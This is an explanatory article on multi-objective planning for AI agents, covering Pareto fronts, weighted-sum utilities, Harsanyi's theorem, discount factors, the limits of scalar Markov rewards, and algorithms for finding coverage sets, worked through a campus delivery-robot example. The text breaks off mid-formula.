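# Multi-objective planning for AI agents whose objectives are learned

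## What does it mean to plan for several objectives, and which parts can be learned?

Multi-objective planning is the study of how an agent should choose a course of action when its users have several conflicting objectives. The agent may be a robot or a program, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Reservoir operators face this problem when they want electricity, irrigation water and flood protection, as do doctors when they weigh the benefit of a long treatment against its side effects. Older methods rely on a person to state the objectives and their relative importance. Many newer ones learn some of this from data, such as people's comparisons of two possible courses of action. Evidence on how well these methods work comes mostly from proofs, simulators and benchmark problems, and rarely from machines in daily use.

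### A delivery robot with three objectives

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a university campus, and its operator cares about delivery time, battery use and the risk of hitting someone. At each junction the robot picks a direction, and the result depends partly on chance because a crowd may block the path. The standard model for this kind of problem is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, a discount factor, and a reward function. At each step, the reward function gives a reward vector, which is a list with one number for each objective, instead of the single number given in an ordinary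 Markov decision process.

More reward is better by convention, so costs carry a minus sign. If crossing a courtyard takes two minutes and five watt-hours and brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, that step earns (−2, −5, −0.001). A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and a plan is the course of action it produces. The return is the total of the reward vectors over one run. Where a task has no natural end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, and the return becomes

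**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. A delivery does end, so the robot can use the plain sum of rewards. Because chance makes runs differ, researchers usually rate a policy by its average return, which they call its value and which is also a vector.

The following table gives invented averages for five plans.

| Plan | Time (minutes) | Energy (watt-hours) | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries | Dominated? |
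|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main road | 10 | 30 | 8 | no |
| B: footpath | 14 | 24 | 3 | no |
| C: park loop | 22 | 28 | 1 | no |
| D: market square | 15 | 32 | 6 | yes, by B |
| E: back lane | 14 | 26 | 3 | yes, by B |

One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The footpath dominates the market square because it is better on all three objectives. It also dominates the back lane because it ties on time and collisions and uses less energy. That leaves the main road, the footpath and the park loop, which form the Pareto front. No route improves on any of these three on one objective without being worse on another.

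To choose among the three routes on the front, the operator needs a utility function (much of the literature says "scalarisation function"), a rule that combines each route's three numbers into one. Suppose she sets a penalty of one point per minute, half a point per watt-hour and two points per collision in a thousand deliveries. The main road then gets 41 penalty points, the footpath 32 and the park loop 38, so the footpath is best. If she triples the penalty for collisions, the totals become 73, 44 and 42, and the robot should go through the park. No set of positive penalties makes the market square the best route. Her utility function may also be non-linear. For example, she might care a great deal about each minute after the first fifteen and hardly at all about the earlier ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) assumes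 only that utility rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Under that assumption, a planner can discard dominated plans before anyone has settled on a utility function.

### Planning with a model and learning by trial

Planning, in the strict sense, means computing a good policy without acting, from transition probabilities and a reward function the agent already has. An agent that lacks them has to act, observe what happens and improve its policy from experience, which is reinforcement learning. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner first estimates the transitions and rewards and then plans with its estimates, while a model-free learner searches for a policy directly.

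Planners and learners face the same trade-offs, because the Pareto front depends on the paths, the battery and the pedestrians. Practice will not make the main road as safe as the park. But learning adds error, so after a few lucky runs through the market square, the robot may wrongly conclude that the route belongs on the front. Hayes and colleagues point out that a model is especially useful when there are several objectives, because an agent that has one can work out the best policy for any utility function without further trials. In 2021, they were surprised at how little research had pursued this.

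### Two senses of "combining criteria"

Planning for several objectives can mean accumulating one criterion across the steps of a plan, or merging several objectives into a single judgement. Travel time and the expected number of collisions both add up across steps. But the operator might care instead about the most dangerous moment of the trip. That criterion is non-additive because it depends on the highest risk at any step rather than the sum of the risks.

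Adding rewards together makes planning easier to compute. Most standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. A planner can therefore rate a junction by looking one step ahead, without keeping track of how the robot got there. Roijers and colleagues stress that this works only for additive returns.

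How the objectives are combined is a separate choice from whether each one is additive. An operator may take a weighted sum of total minutes and worst risk, which is a linear combination even though worst risk is not additive. For the operator who minds only late minutes, the criterion is additive but her utility is non-linear. Weng observes that objectives can be combined in the reward vector of each step, in the totals of a whole run, or in the average values of a policy. A weighted sum leads to the same solutions at all three levels, but a non-linear rule generally does not.

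### Why keep the objectives apart?

Some researchers see no need for multi-objective planning. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If so, a designer could merge the objectives once and give the result to an ordinary planner. According to Roijers and colleagues, the designer would first have to specify the utility function, including its weights, and then construct a single-objective problem with additive returns whose expected return equals that utility. They describe three scenarios in which this conversion is "impossible, infeasible, or undesirable".

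A planner cannot combine several objectives into one if their weights are unknown at the time of planning. For example, a public transport system may have to limit both travel time and pollution, where the cost of pollution depends on credits whose market price changes daily. If the system is too complex to replan every morning, the planner can prepare a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for any price, then easily choose among them once the day's price is known.

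Conversion is infeasible when nobody can state the weights or even the form of the utility function. For example, a new train line might spoil a beautiful view, and the planning committee may disagree about what the view is worth. Here too the planner produces a set of policies, but people choose one by comparing the alternatives, and their utility function stays implicit. Roijers and colleagues call this the decision support scenario.

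In the remaining scenario, the designer knows the weights but the utility is non-linear. Converting the problem to a single objective is then undesirable because the merged rewards from each step may no longer sum to the utility of the whole trip. For the operator who minds only late minutes, how much a two-minute wait matters depends on how long the robot has already been under way. The designer can include elapsed time in the state, but if the robot tracks 30 possible minute counts, a campus with 200 junctions then has 6,000 states, and tracking energy as well multiplies that number further.

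This counts less against the reward hypothesis than it may seem. Roijers and colleagues concede that someone could price the lost view by the fall in nearby house prices, and needing a larger state space doesn't refute the hypothesis. Except where the weights do not exist yet, their argument is about practicality. People find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, and a planner that works on separate objectives can show them the alternatives first.

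Hayes and colleagues add that separate objectives make an agent's mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase. If it has learned a single merged value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have almost removed the danger to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave that danger too much weight, since the two faults need different repairs.

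A planner that returns a set of policies also needs a different kind of score. This is usually the hypervolume, the size of the region of objective values that the set matches or beats, bounded by a fixed reference point. On time and collisions alone, with the reference point at 30 minutes and 10 collisions, the three undominated campus routes have a hypervolume of 136. Hayes and colleagues recommend other measures because hypervolume doesn't correspond to any benefit a user would recognise and the reference point is arbitrary. Moving the reference point to 60 minutes raises the park loop's contribution from 16 to 76 but leaves the main road's at 8.

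### What an agent can learn, and what people still specify

An agent can learn the objectives themselves, usually with a reward model, a function that estimates the reward for taking an action in a given state. Its designers fit it to feedback, typically so that the runs people preferred receive higher total rewards. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward model that outputs a vector, with one reward for each objective. Each comparison in their data comes with stated weights, so the person answers a question such as "which of these two drives is better if safety counts for 70 per cent and speed for 30?" The designer supplies those weights and the number of objectives.

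Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop the stated weights. Their expert compares two runs and may prefer one, call them equal, or call them incomparable, which shows where objectives conflict. They still assume the number of objectives is known, but consider this a mild assumption because the engineer need only know which criteria matter. The alternative, finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a finite set of such judgements, is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the set grows.

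Learning only the weights is a smaller task. Hayes and colleagues describe an algorithm, interactive Thompson sampling, that alternates between acting and asking the user questions, and fits the weights to the answers. It works on problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, and the designer provides the reward vectors and the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. Another technique, successor features, starts from a single reward and factors it into features and weights. Hayes and colleagues think this is wasteful in many real problems, because engineers often built the single reward by combining several measured quantities, and the agent then recovers only part of the information they discarded.

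If a weighted sum is too rigid, the agent can learn the shape of the utility function. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its uncertainty, to users' rankings and pairwise comparisons of policies. The objectives, the candidate policies and the assumption that more of each objective is better are given, not learned. In tests with simulated users, starting from an equally weighted sum helped at first but became a hindrance as answers accumulated, and Zintgraf and colleagues recommend removing it after the first few queries. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses a similar idea to choose which designs to test. It models each objective separately and fits the utility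 function to pairwise comparisons, so people specify the objectives, and the method learns their values and how to combine them.

Some people make no trade-offs until their most important concern is satisfied. A lexicographic order represents this kind of preference. The robot compares two routes on collisions first, and considers time only if the difference in collisions is negligible. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) learns such an order from comparisons, together with the reward functions it ranks and the thresholds below which a difference counts as negligible. Earlier methods needed a list of relevant attributes and learned only their order. The designer still decides how many reward functions to allow and whether strict priority is the right form.

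A limit is similar to a priority, since any plan that breaks the limit ranks below every plan that respects it. It consists of a cost function and a threshold, and an agent may have to learn either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains how to infer limits from expert demonstrations. In its grid-world example, the agent plans the shortest path to a goal and finds that the expert took a detour. It infers that the cells the expert avoided are forbidden and plans again, repeating until its path matches the expert's. The reward usually has to be known already, because many combinations of rewards and limits would explain the same detour.

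Researchers have often neglected the threshold. According to *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025), earlier work on online learning with safety constraints assumed that designers could define thresholds in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknown and infers them from preferences. It fixes the threshold at zero without losing generality, because the learned cost function can include any offset. For example, requiring a cost to be at most five is the same as requiring the cost minus five to be at most zero.

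Finally, an agent can learn a value model, which predicts how an unfinished plan will turn out on each objective. A reward model estimates the reward for the next step, whereas a value model estimates the total over all the remaining steps. For example, it might estimate how many more minutes, watt-hours and collisions to expect if the robot turns left. Agents often need a value model even when people have specified every objective exactly, because a turn has too many possible consequences to enumerate. Mu and colleagues learn both models, and their value model takes the weights as an input because the robot's later choices depend on them. Any error in the reward model then passes into the value model.

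People usually choose the list of objectives, and they may notice only late that it is incomplete. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with a single pollution objective. Someone inspects a map of the pollution its policies would cause and sees high levels around a school. The remedy is to split the objective in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals, and plan again.

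## When is a weighted sum of the objectives enough?

The operator who assigned one penalty point per minute, half a point per watt-hour and two points per collision was using a weighted sum. The practical case for this is strong, because weighting the objectives at each step leads to the same solution as weighting their totals. A planner can therefore merge the objectives at each step and use any single-objective method. The theoretical case comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few plausible rules about choice under uncertainty must combine objectives with fixed weights.

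### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wanted to know how a society should combine the preferences of its members, but the mathematics is the same when one user combines several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for agents that choose policies. It assumes that the ranking of policies on each objective alone satisfies four axioms, and that the combined ranking satisfies them too. The axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

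- Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C is better than one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

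Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the option with the highest average utility.

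Harsanyi's other assumption is Pareto indifference: if two options are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. From these assumptions it follows that

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₖVₖ

where V is the combined value of a policy, V₁ to Vₖ are its average utilities on the k objectives, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

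By Pareto indifference, two policies that agree on V₁ to Vₖ must have the same combined value, so V is a function of those k numbers alone. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each Vᵢ of the coin toss is halfway between its values for the two policies, because utilities are averages, and so is V. The same holds for any other odds, with the average weighted accordingly. A function that always behaves this way has a graph with no curve, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Anyone who wants a curved function must reject one of the axioms or deny that two policies tied on every objective are tied overall.

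The theorem does not specify the weights. They can be negative, because Pareto indifference only applies when everyone is indifferent between two options. Pitis chooses this weak condition so that the combined preference can oppose a sociopath's when everyone else is indifferent. The weights must be positive if we also require that any change that benefits someone and harms no one is an improvement overall. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so it fails if the robot serves two people who disagree about how likely a crowd is. Pitis suggests applying the agent's probabilities to everyone's preferences, which makes sense when the agent is better informed than the people it serves.

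### Three plans that defeat the weights

Harsanyi's weights apply to utilities, but planners usually weight returns, such as minutes or watt-hours. A small example in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference matters. An agent takes two steps, and its second action determines whether its return on two objectives is (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). All three plans are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another improves the return on one objective and reduces it on the other. The table gives their weighted sums for three choices of weights.

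| Plan | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 9) | 2.6 | 5 | 7.4 |

No weighted sum makes the middle plan, (4, 4), the best choice. If the weights sum to one, it always scores 4, while the better of the outer two plans scores at least 5. When the plans are plotted with one objective on each axis, points with equal scores for any given weights form a straight line, and a planner finds the best plan by moving that line outward until it reaches the last one. The middle plan lies below the segment joining (9, 1) to (1, 9), which passes through (5, 5), so the last plan the line reaches is always an outer one. A convex coverage set, which holds a best plan for every choice of weights, can therefore omit the middle plan.

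Whether this is a loss depends on how the user feels about chance. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the outer plans averages (5, 5), which beats the middle plan's (4, 4) on both objectives, so a user who cares only about averages over many runs doesn't need the middle plan. But each run still ends at (9, 1) or (1, 9). Kim and colleagues use the sum of the logarithms of the two returns as the utility, which rewards balance because it ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. If this utility is applied to the average return (SER), the coin toss scores log 25 and the middle plan log 16. If it is applied to each run before averaging (ESR), the coin toss scores only log 9, so the middle plan is better.

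The user who judges each run is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because she adds up utilities with equal weights, and each utility is the logarithm of a return. She values an even chance of 1 or 9 on one objective the same as a certain 3, so the raw return is not her utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A weighted sum works once each objective is on the right scale. However, the planner can then no longer merge the objectives step by step, because the logarithm of a total return is not the sum of the logarithms of each step's reward.

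### Objectives with different discount factors

Even when every objective is on the right scale, fixed weights can fail if some objectives are more impatient than others. Pitis shows this with a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because most of its pleasure is immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding the two discounted totals with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem permits, gives these values:

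| Schedule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best schedule is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 again and working at 0.3, so it plays and postpones work by another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst schedule in the table.

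Pitis proves that this problem is general. He adds an axiom, dynamic consistency, which requires a preference between plans for tomorrow to be the same today as it will be tomorrow. He also requires that the method of combining objectives work for any set of objectives that satisfy the axioms, including objectives with different discount factors, and that it give every objective a nonzero weight. If there are at least three policies, none of them a random mixture of the other two, no combined preference can meet all these conditions and Harsanyi's.

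The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent takes one action and then follows one of two policies. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the two policies' values for objectives 1 and 2, counted from the next step on. If we split the combined value into objectives and then discount each at its own rate, the difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. If we discount the combined value at its own rate γ and then split it, the difference is γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). These must be equal. With three policies, some random mixture of two of them has the same value as the third on objective 1 but not on objective 2. Then D₁ is zero, and the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ. Another mixture matches the third on objective 2 instead, which gives γ₁ = γ. So both objectives must have the same discount factor, which contradicts the requirement that they may differ. If the factors are the same, fixed weights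 work.

His remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After the procrastinator's first day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned, and work's advantage keeps growing. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective instead of its full history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

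This remedy needs little memory, but it has a bigger drawback. The user's preferences on the first day now govern all the agent's later planning. Relative to the weight on work, the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day, and after ten days it is less than 0.3 per cent as large. The agent will never play again, even if its user has changed her mind. Pitis regards this as a strong objection to full dynamic consistency over long periods and proposes a compromise, historical discounting, in which the influence of old weights gradually fades. In his numerical example, the user comes to value a day of play every ten days. With a fading factor of 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, out of a possible 3.200.

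The remedy also leaves the discount factor of the combined preference undetermined. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against settling it with whatever seems to work. His evidence is a set of proofs and this toy problem, so it doesn't show how often different discount factors cause trouble in practice.

### What a single reward cannot express

The procrastinator needs a reward that depends on the past, but standard planning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that one Markov reward can replace several objectives only if a weighted sum of the original rewards would also work. They compare their theorem to Harsanyi's, but theirs covers infinitely many possible runs and only the gambles that an agent can produce by choosing a policy.

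This rules out several natural ways to combine objectives:

- maximising whichever objective has the lowest average return;
- giving one objective strict priority over another;
- counting how many objectives reach a target;
- maximising one objective subject to a limit on another.

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces any of these, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets. In the case of strict priority, a large enough penalty for collisions does put safety first when the robot picks from a fixed list of three campus routes. But if the robot may choose between routes at random, one policy can save a noticeable amount of time over another with an arbitrarily small increase in collisions, so no finite penalty is large enough.

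Skalse and Abate's result depends on their definition of expressing a task, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. They require this because learning agents rarely find the best policy and need guidance in choosing among the rest. If the reward only has to make one desired policy optimal, the problem becomes trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can give a reward of +1 for every action the desired policy would take and −1 for every other action. But the designer would then already need to know the policy that planning is meant to find.

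Skalse and Abate find a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a curved utility function. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, any Markov reward that ranks all conceivable runs in the same order as the original reward must produce returns that are a rescaled and shifted copy of the original returns, so it can't introduce a curve. There are exceptions when the environment rules out many runs. For example, if only one path leads to each state, the state determines the history, so the reward can depend on the history. The designer would need to know the environment in detail to construct such a reward, and it might not work in other environments.

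Some tasks concern what an agent could do. For example, a robot that must always be able to return to the start has to avoid places from which it can't, but it doesn't have to go back. In one known environment, a designer could list those places and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses such a task in every environment.

### What a scalar reward requires

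Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a single reward can represent. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markov reward exists for it exactly when the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this fifth axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

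The operator who minds only the minutes after the fifteenth violates the fifth axiom. She is indifferent between a 5-minute trip and a 15-minute one, but if a ten-minute wait comes first, she strongly prefers the shorter trip. Multiplying indifference by a factor cannot produce a preference. The procrastinator also violates the axiom, because an extra day beforehand halves the strength of a preference about play but reduces one about work by only a tenth. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms alone guarantee a reward, which is the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. Memory can repair such violations, because an ordinary planner can use this reward if the state records the relevant part of the past, such as elapsed time.

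Memory doesn't help with violations of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence, as the campus routes illustrate. Suppose the robot must minimise its average time but may average no more than five collisions per thousand deliveries. The footpath, with 14 minutes and 3 collisions, is then better than the main road, with 10 minutes and 8 collisions, because the main road breaks the limit. But suppose the robot makes half its trips by the park loop, which takes 22 minutes and causes 1 collision. Using the footpath for the other half gives an average of 18 minutes and 2 collisions, while using the main road gives 16 minutes and 4.5 collisions. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the main road is now the better choice. Independence forbids this reversal, even though the operator's rule is reasonable. Strict priorities violate continuity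 instead, because when safety comes first, no chance of a faster trip makes up for a slightly higher risk.

The completeness assumption also excludes users who find some outcomes incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals that are comparable and commensurable. The experts whom Drago and colleagues consult may call two runs incomparable. Giving each run a single score can't represent that answer, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

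These theorems establish only whether an exact representation exists. Skalse and Abate leave open whether anyone can bound the loss from using a single reward as an approximation. They point out that most algorithms for learning rewards from people assume a scalar Markov reward, so those algorithms fit the wrong kind of model whenever the user has a preference that such a reward can't express. Choosing a replacement for the scalar reward is also difficult. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective. They suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general, and several of the more practical ones can each express tasks that the others can't.

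### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

The same issues divide researchers on intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward. Sutton, one of the four authors, makes a related claim about goals in his reward hypothesis. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution to specialised problems, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover these special cases.

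Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce some abilities, including knowledge, learning and imitation. They object that weighted sums miss some of the plans on the Pareto front and can't represent strict priorities. They add that an agent that receives only a merged reward has no basis for adapting if its goals change, whereas one that receives the whole vector can learn about objectives that don't matter yet. They also argue that the multi-objective problem is more general than the scalar one, not less, because a scalar reward is a reward vector of length one.

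This last exchange settles little, because a scalar problem is a special case of a vector problem, but a vector problem is also equivalent to a scalar problem with enough memory if its user has complete preferences that satisfy the four axioms. Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is also less decisive than they suggest. They say that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. If that difference is one of discounting, Pitis's changing weights combine the two, and the agent only has to remember one number for each.

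Who is right depends partly on what information a scalar reward may use, and even more on whether anyone has settled the preferences beforehand. A single number can represent risk aversion, as Silver and colleagues claim, if it may depend on the return so far, but not if it must be a Markov reward on the original states. If the preferences are settled and satisfy the four axioms, a single reward is enough and separate objectives are a convenience. Vamplew and colleagues have the better case when the user's priorities may change, when she insists on limits or strict priorities, or when she can't yet compare some outcomes. None of this refutes the hypothesis about how intelligence arises, since an agent might become very capable by maximising a reward that doesn't accurately represent anyone's preferences.

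## How does a planner choose among plans that trade one objective for another?

How a planner can handle a trade-off depends on what its user has decided beforehand. If she knows she will use a weighted sum but hasn't chosen the weights, the planner can prepare a best plan for every choice of weights. If she can rank the objectives, it can optimise them in order of importance. If she can set an upper limit on one objective, it can maximise another within that limit. All the methods below assume that a plan's total for each objective is the sum of the values at each step, because a criterion such as the highest risk at any step must be calculated differently.

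### A best plan for every choice of weights

A planner that doesn't yet know the weights can compute a convex coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) distinguishes this set from the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some choice of weights. The coverage set may be smaller because it needs only one of two policies that always tie. The main road, footpath and park loop in the campus example all belong to the coverage set because each is best for some weights.

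Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008, computes this set by working backwards. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that can follow. Here each state s has a set of vectors V(s), and the update is

Q(s, a) = ⊕ T(s, a, s′) [**R**(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = prune(Q(s, a₁) ∪ Q(s, a₂) ∪ …)

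where T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, **R** is the reward vector of that step, and ⊕ runs over the possible next states and forms every sum of one vector from each.

Suppose the delivery robot has two steps left and its operator cares about minutes and watt-hours. It can cross a bridge, which costs (2, 2). Beyond the bridge, the path is clear half the time and crowded half the time. On a clear path, the robot can drive fast for (2, 8) or slowly for (6, 4). On a crowded path, driving fast costs (6, 10) and driving slowly (12, 6). Alternatively, it can take a tunnel for (4, 3) and then a ramp for (6, 5). These are costs, so smaller numbers are better, and there is no discounting. The planner updates the starting state in four steps:

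1. It shifts each successor's set by the cost of the bridge. The clear path now has (4, 10) and (8, 6), and the crowded path has (8, 12) and (14, 8).
2. It picks one vector for each chance outcome and averages them by probability. Two choices on each path give four combinations.
3. It takes the union over actions, which adds the tunnel's total of (10, 8).
4. It prunes every vector that is not the best for any weights.

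| Plan | Minutes | Watt-hours | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then fast on either path | 6 | 11 | yes |
| Bridge, then slow if clear and fast if crowded | 8 | 9 | yes |
| Bridge, then fast if clear and slow if crowded | 9 | 9 | no, dominated |
| Bridge, then slow on either path | 11 | 7 | yes |
| Tunnel and ramp | 10 | 8 | no, best for no weights |

No other plan dominates the tunnel plan, but it beats the 8-minute plan only if a watt-hour is worth more than two minutes, and the 11-minute plan only if a watt-hour is worth less than one. Both can't be true, so the tunnel plan is never the best choice. The operator can choose among the other three plans once she knows how many minutes a watt-hour is worth. If it is worth less than one minute, the robot should always drive fast, and if it is worth more than one and a half, the robot should always drive slowly. In between, the robot should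 drive slowly only on a clear path, where saving four watt-hours takes four extra minutes, rather than the six it takes when the path isn't clear.

The size of the sets limits this method. If an action has five possible outcomes and each has a set of ten vectors, the planner forms 100,000 combinations before it prunes any. Whiteson and Roijers note that the method generates many unnecessary vectors, and that removing them by convex pruning takes a lot of computation because the planner has to solve linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. Pareto pruning, which removes only dominated vectors, takes less computation per comparison but leaves far more vectors. In their smallest example, with one state and two actions, three rounds of updates leave two vectors after convex pruning and eight after Pareto pruning, and the Pareto set doubles every round. They conclude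 that a planner often doesn't need the full Pareto front, which is necessary only if the utility function may be non-linear and the policy isn't allowed to randomise, as in medical treatment.

Optimistic linear support avoids handling sets at every state. It combines the objectives using one choice of weights, runs an ordinary planner on the result, and uses the answer to choose the next weights. In an example from Whiteson and Roijers, putting all the weight on one objective and then on the other gives plans with returns (7, 2) and (1, 8). Both plans score 4.5 at equal weights. If we plot the best possible score against the weight, the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. It passes through 7 and 8 at the two extremes, so an undiscovered plan could score at most 7.5 at equal weights.

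The planner therefore tries equal weights and finds (5, 6), which scores 5.5. This plan ties with (1, 8) when the first objective has a third of the weight, and with (7, 2) when it has two thirds. At either weighting, an undiscovered plan could improve the score by at most two thirds of a point. If runs at these two weightings find nothing better, the set is complete after five runs. The method always stops after a finite number of runs, and if the ordinary planner is accurate to within some error, so is the resulting set. According to Whiteson and Roijers, the method is faster than convex hull value iteration for small and medium numbers of objectives, and slower for large numbers.

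If the robot may randomise, the Pareto front also includes mixtures of these plans. With two objectives, a planner finds the mixtures by joining neighbouring plans with straight lines. With three or more objectives, the plans alone don't show which mixtures belong on the front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) solves this problem geometrically. The average returns of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that doesn't randomise. The paper proves that two corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state.

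Li and colleagues' planner first finds one corner of the Pareto front by optimising a single weighted sum of the objectives. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and works out which faces around the corner lie on the front. It repeats this at each neighbouring corner until it has visited them all. A robot with 200 junctions and three directions at each has 3²⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but only 400 of them differ from any given policy at a single junction. The method requires a fully known model and some chance of starting in every state, and its running time still grows with the number of corners. Li and colleagues checked that it finds the full front, but only on problems with five or eight states and at most seven actions.

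### Plans that no weights select

No weighted sum selects the plan (4, 4) from the previous section over (9, 1) and (1, 9), but a user who rules out choosing randomly between those two may still want it. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds such plans and shows at every stage how much it might still be missing. The method repeatedly uses a single-objective solver, called an oracle, to search for a plan that beats a given reference point on every objective.

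With these three plans, the method first maximises each objective separately, which yields (9, 1) and (1, 9) and shows that no plan can score above 9 on either objective. Minimising each objective gives a lower corner of (1, 1). Any undiscovered plan must lie in the square between (1, 1) and (9, 9), so the user might be missing up to 8 points on some objective. The oracle then searches for a plan that beats (1, 1) on both objectives and returns (4, 4). The method can now rule out everything worse than (4, 4), as well as anything better on both objectives, because the oracle would have returned that instead. Two rectangles remain, one between (1, 4) and (4, 9) and one between (4, 1) and (9, 4), and the most the user could be missing falls from 8 points to 3. The oracle finds nothing that beats (1, 4) or (4, 1) on both objectives, so the search ends after three queries.

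The user can also stop once the possible loss falls below a tolerance. If the range of each objective is k₁, k₂, … tolerances wide, the method needs at most

k₁k₂…k_d − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(k_d − 1)

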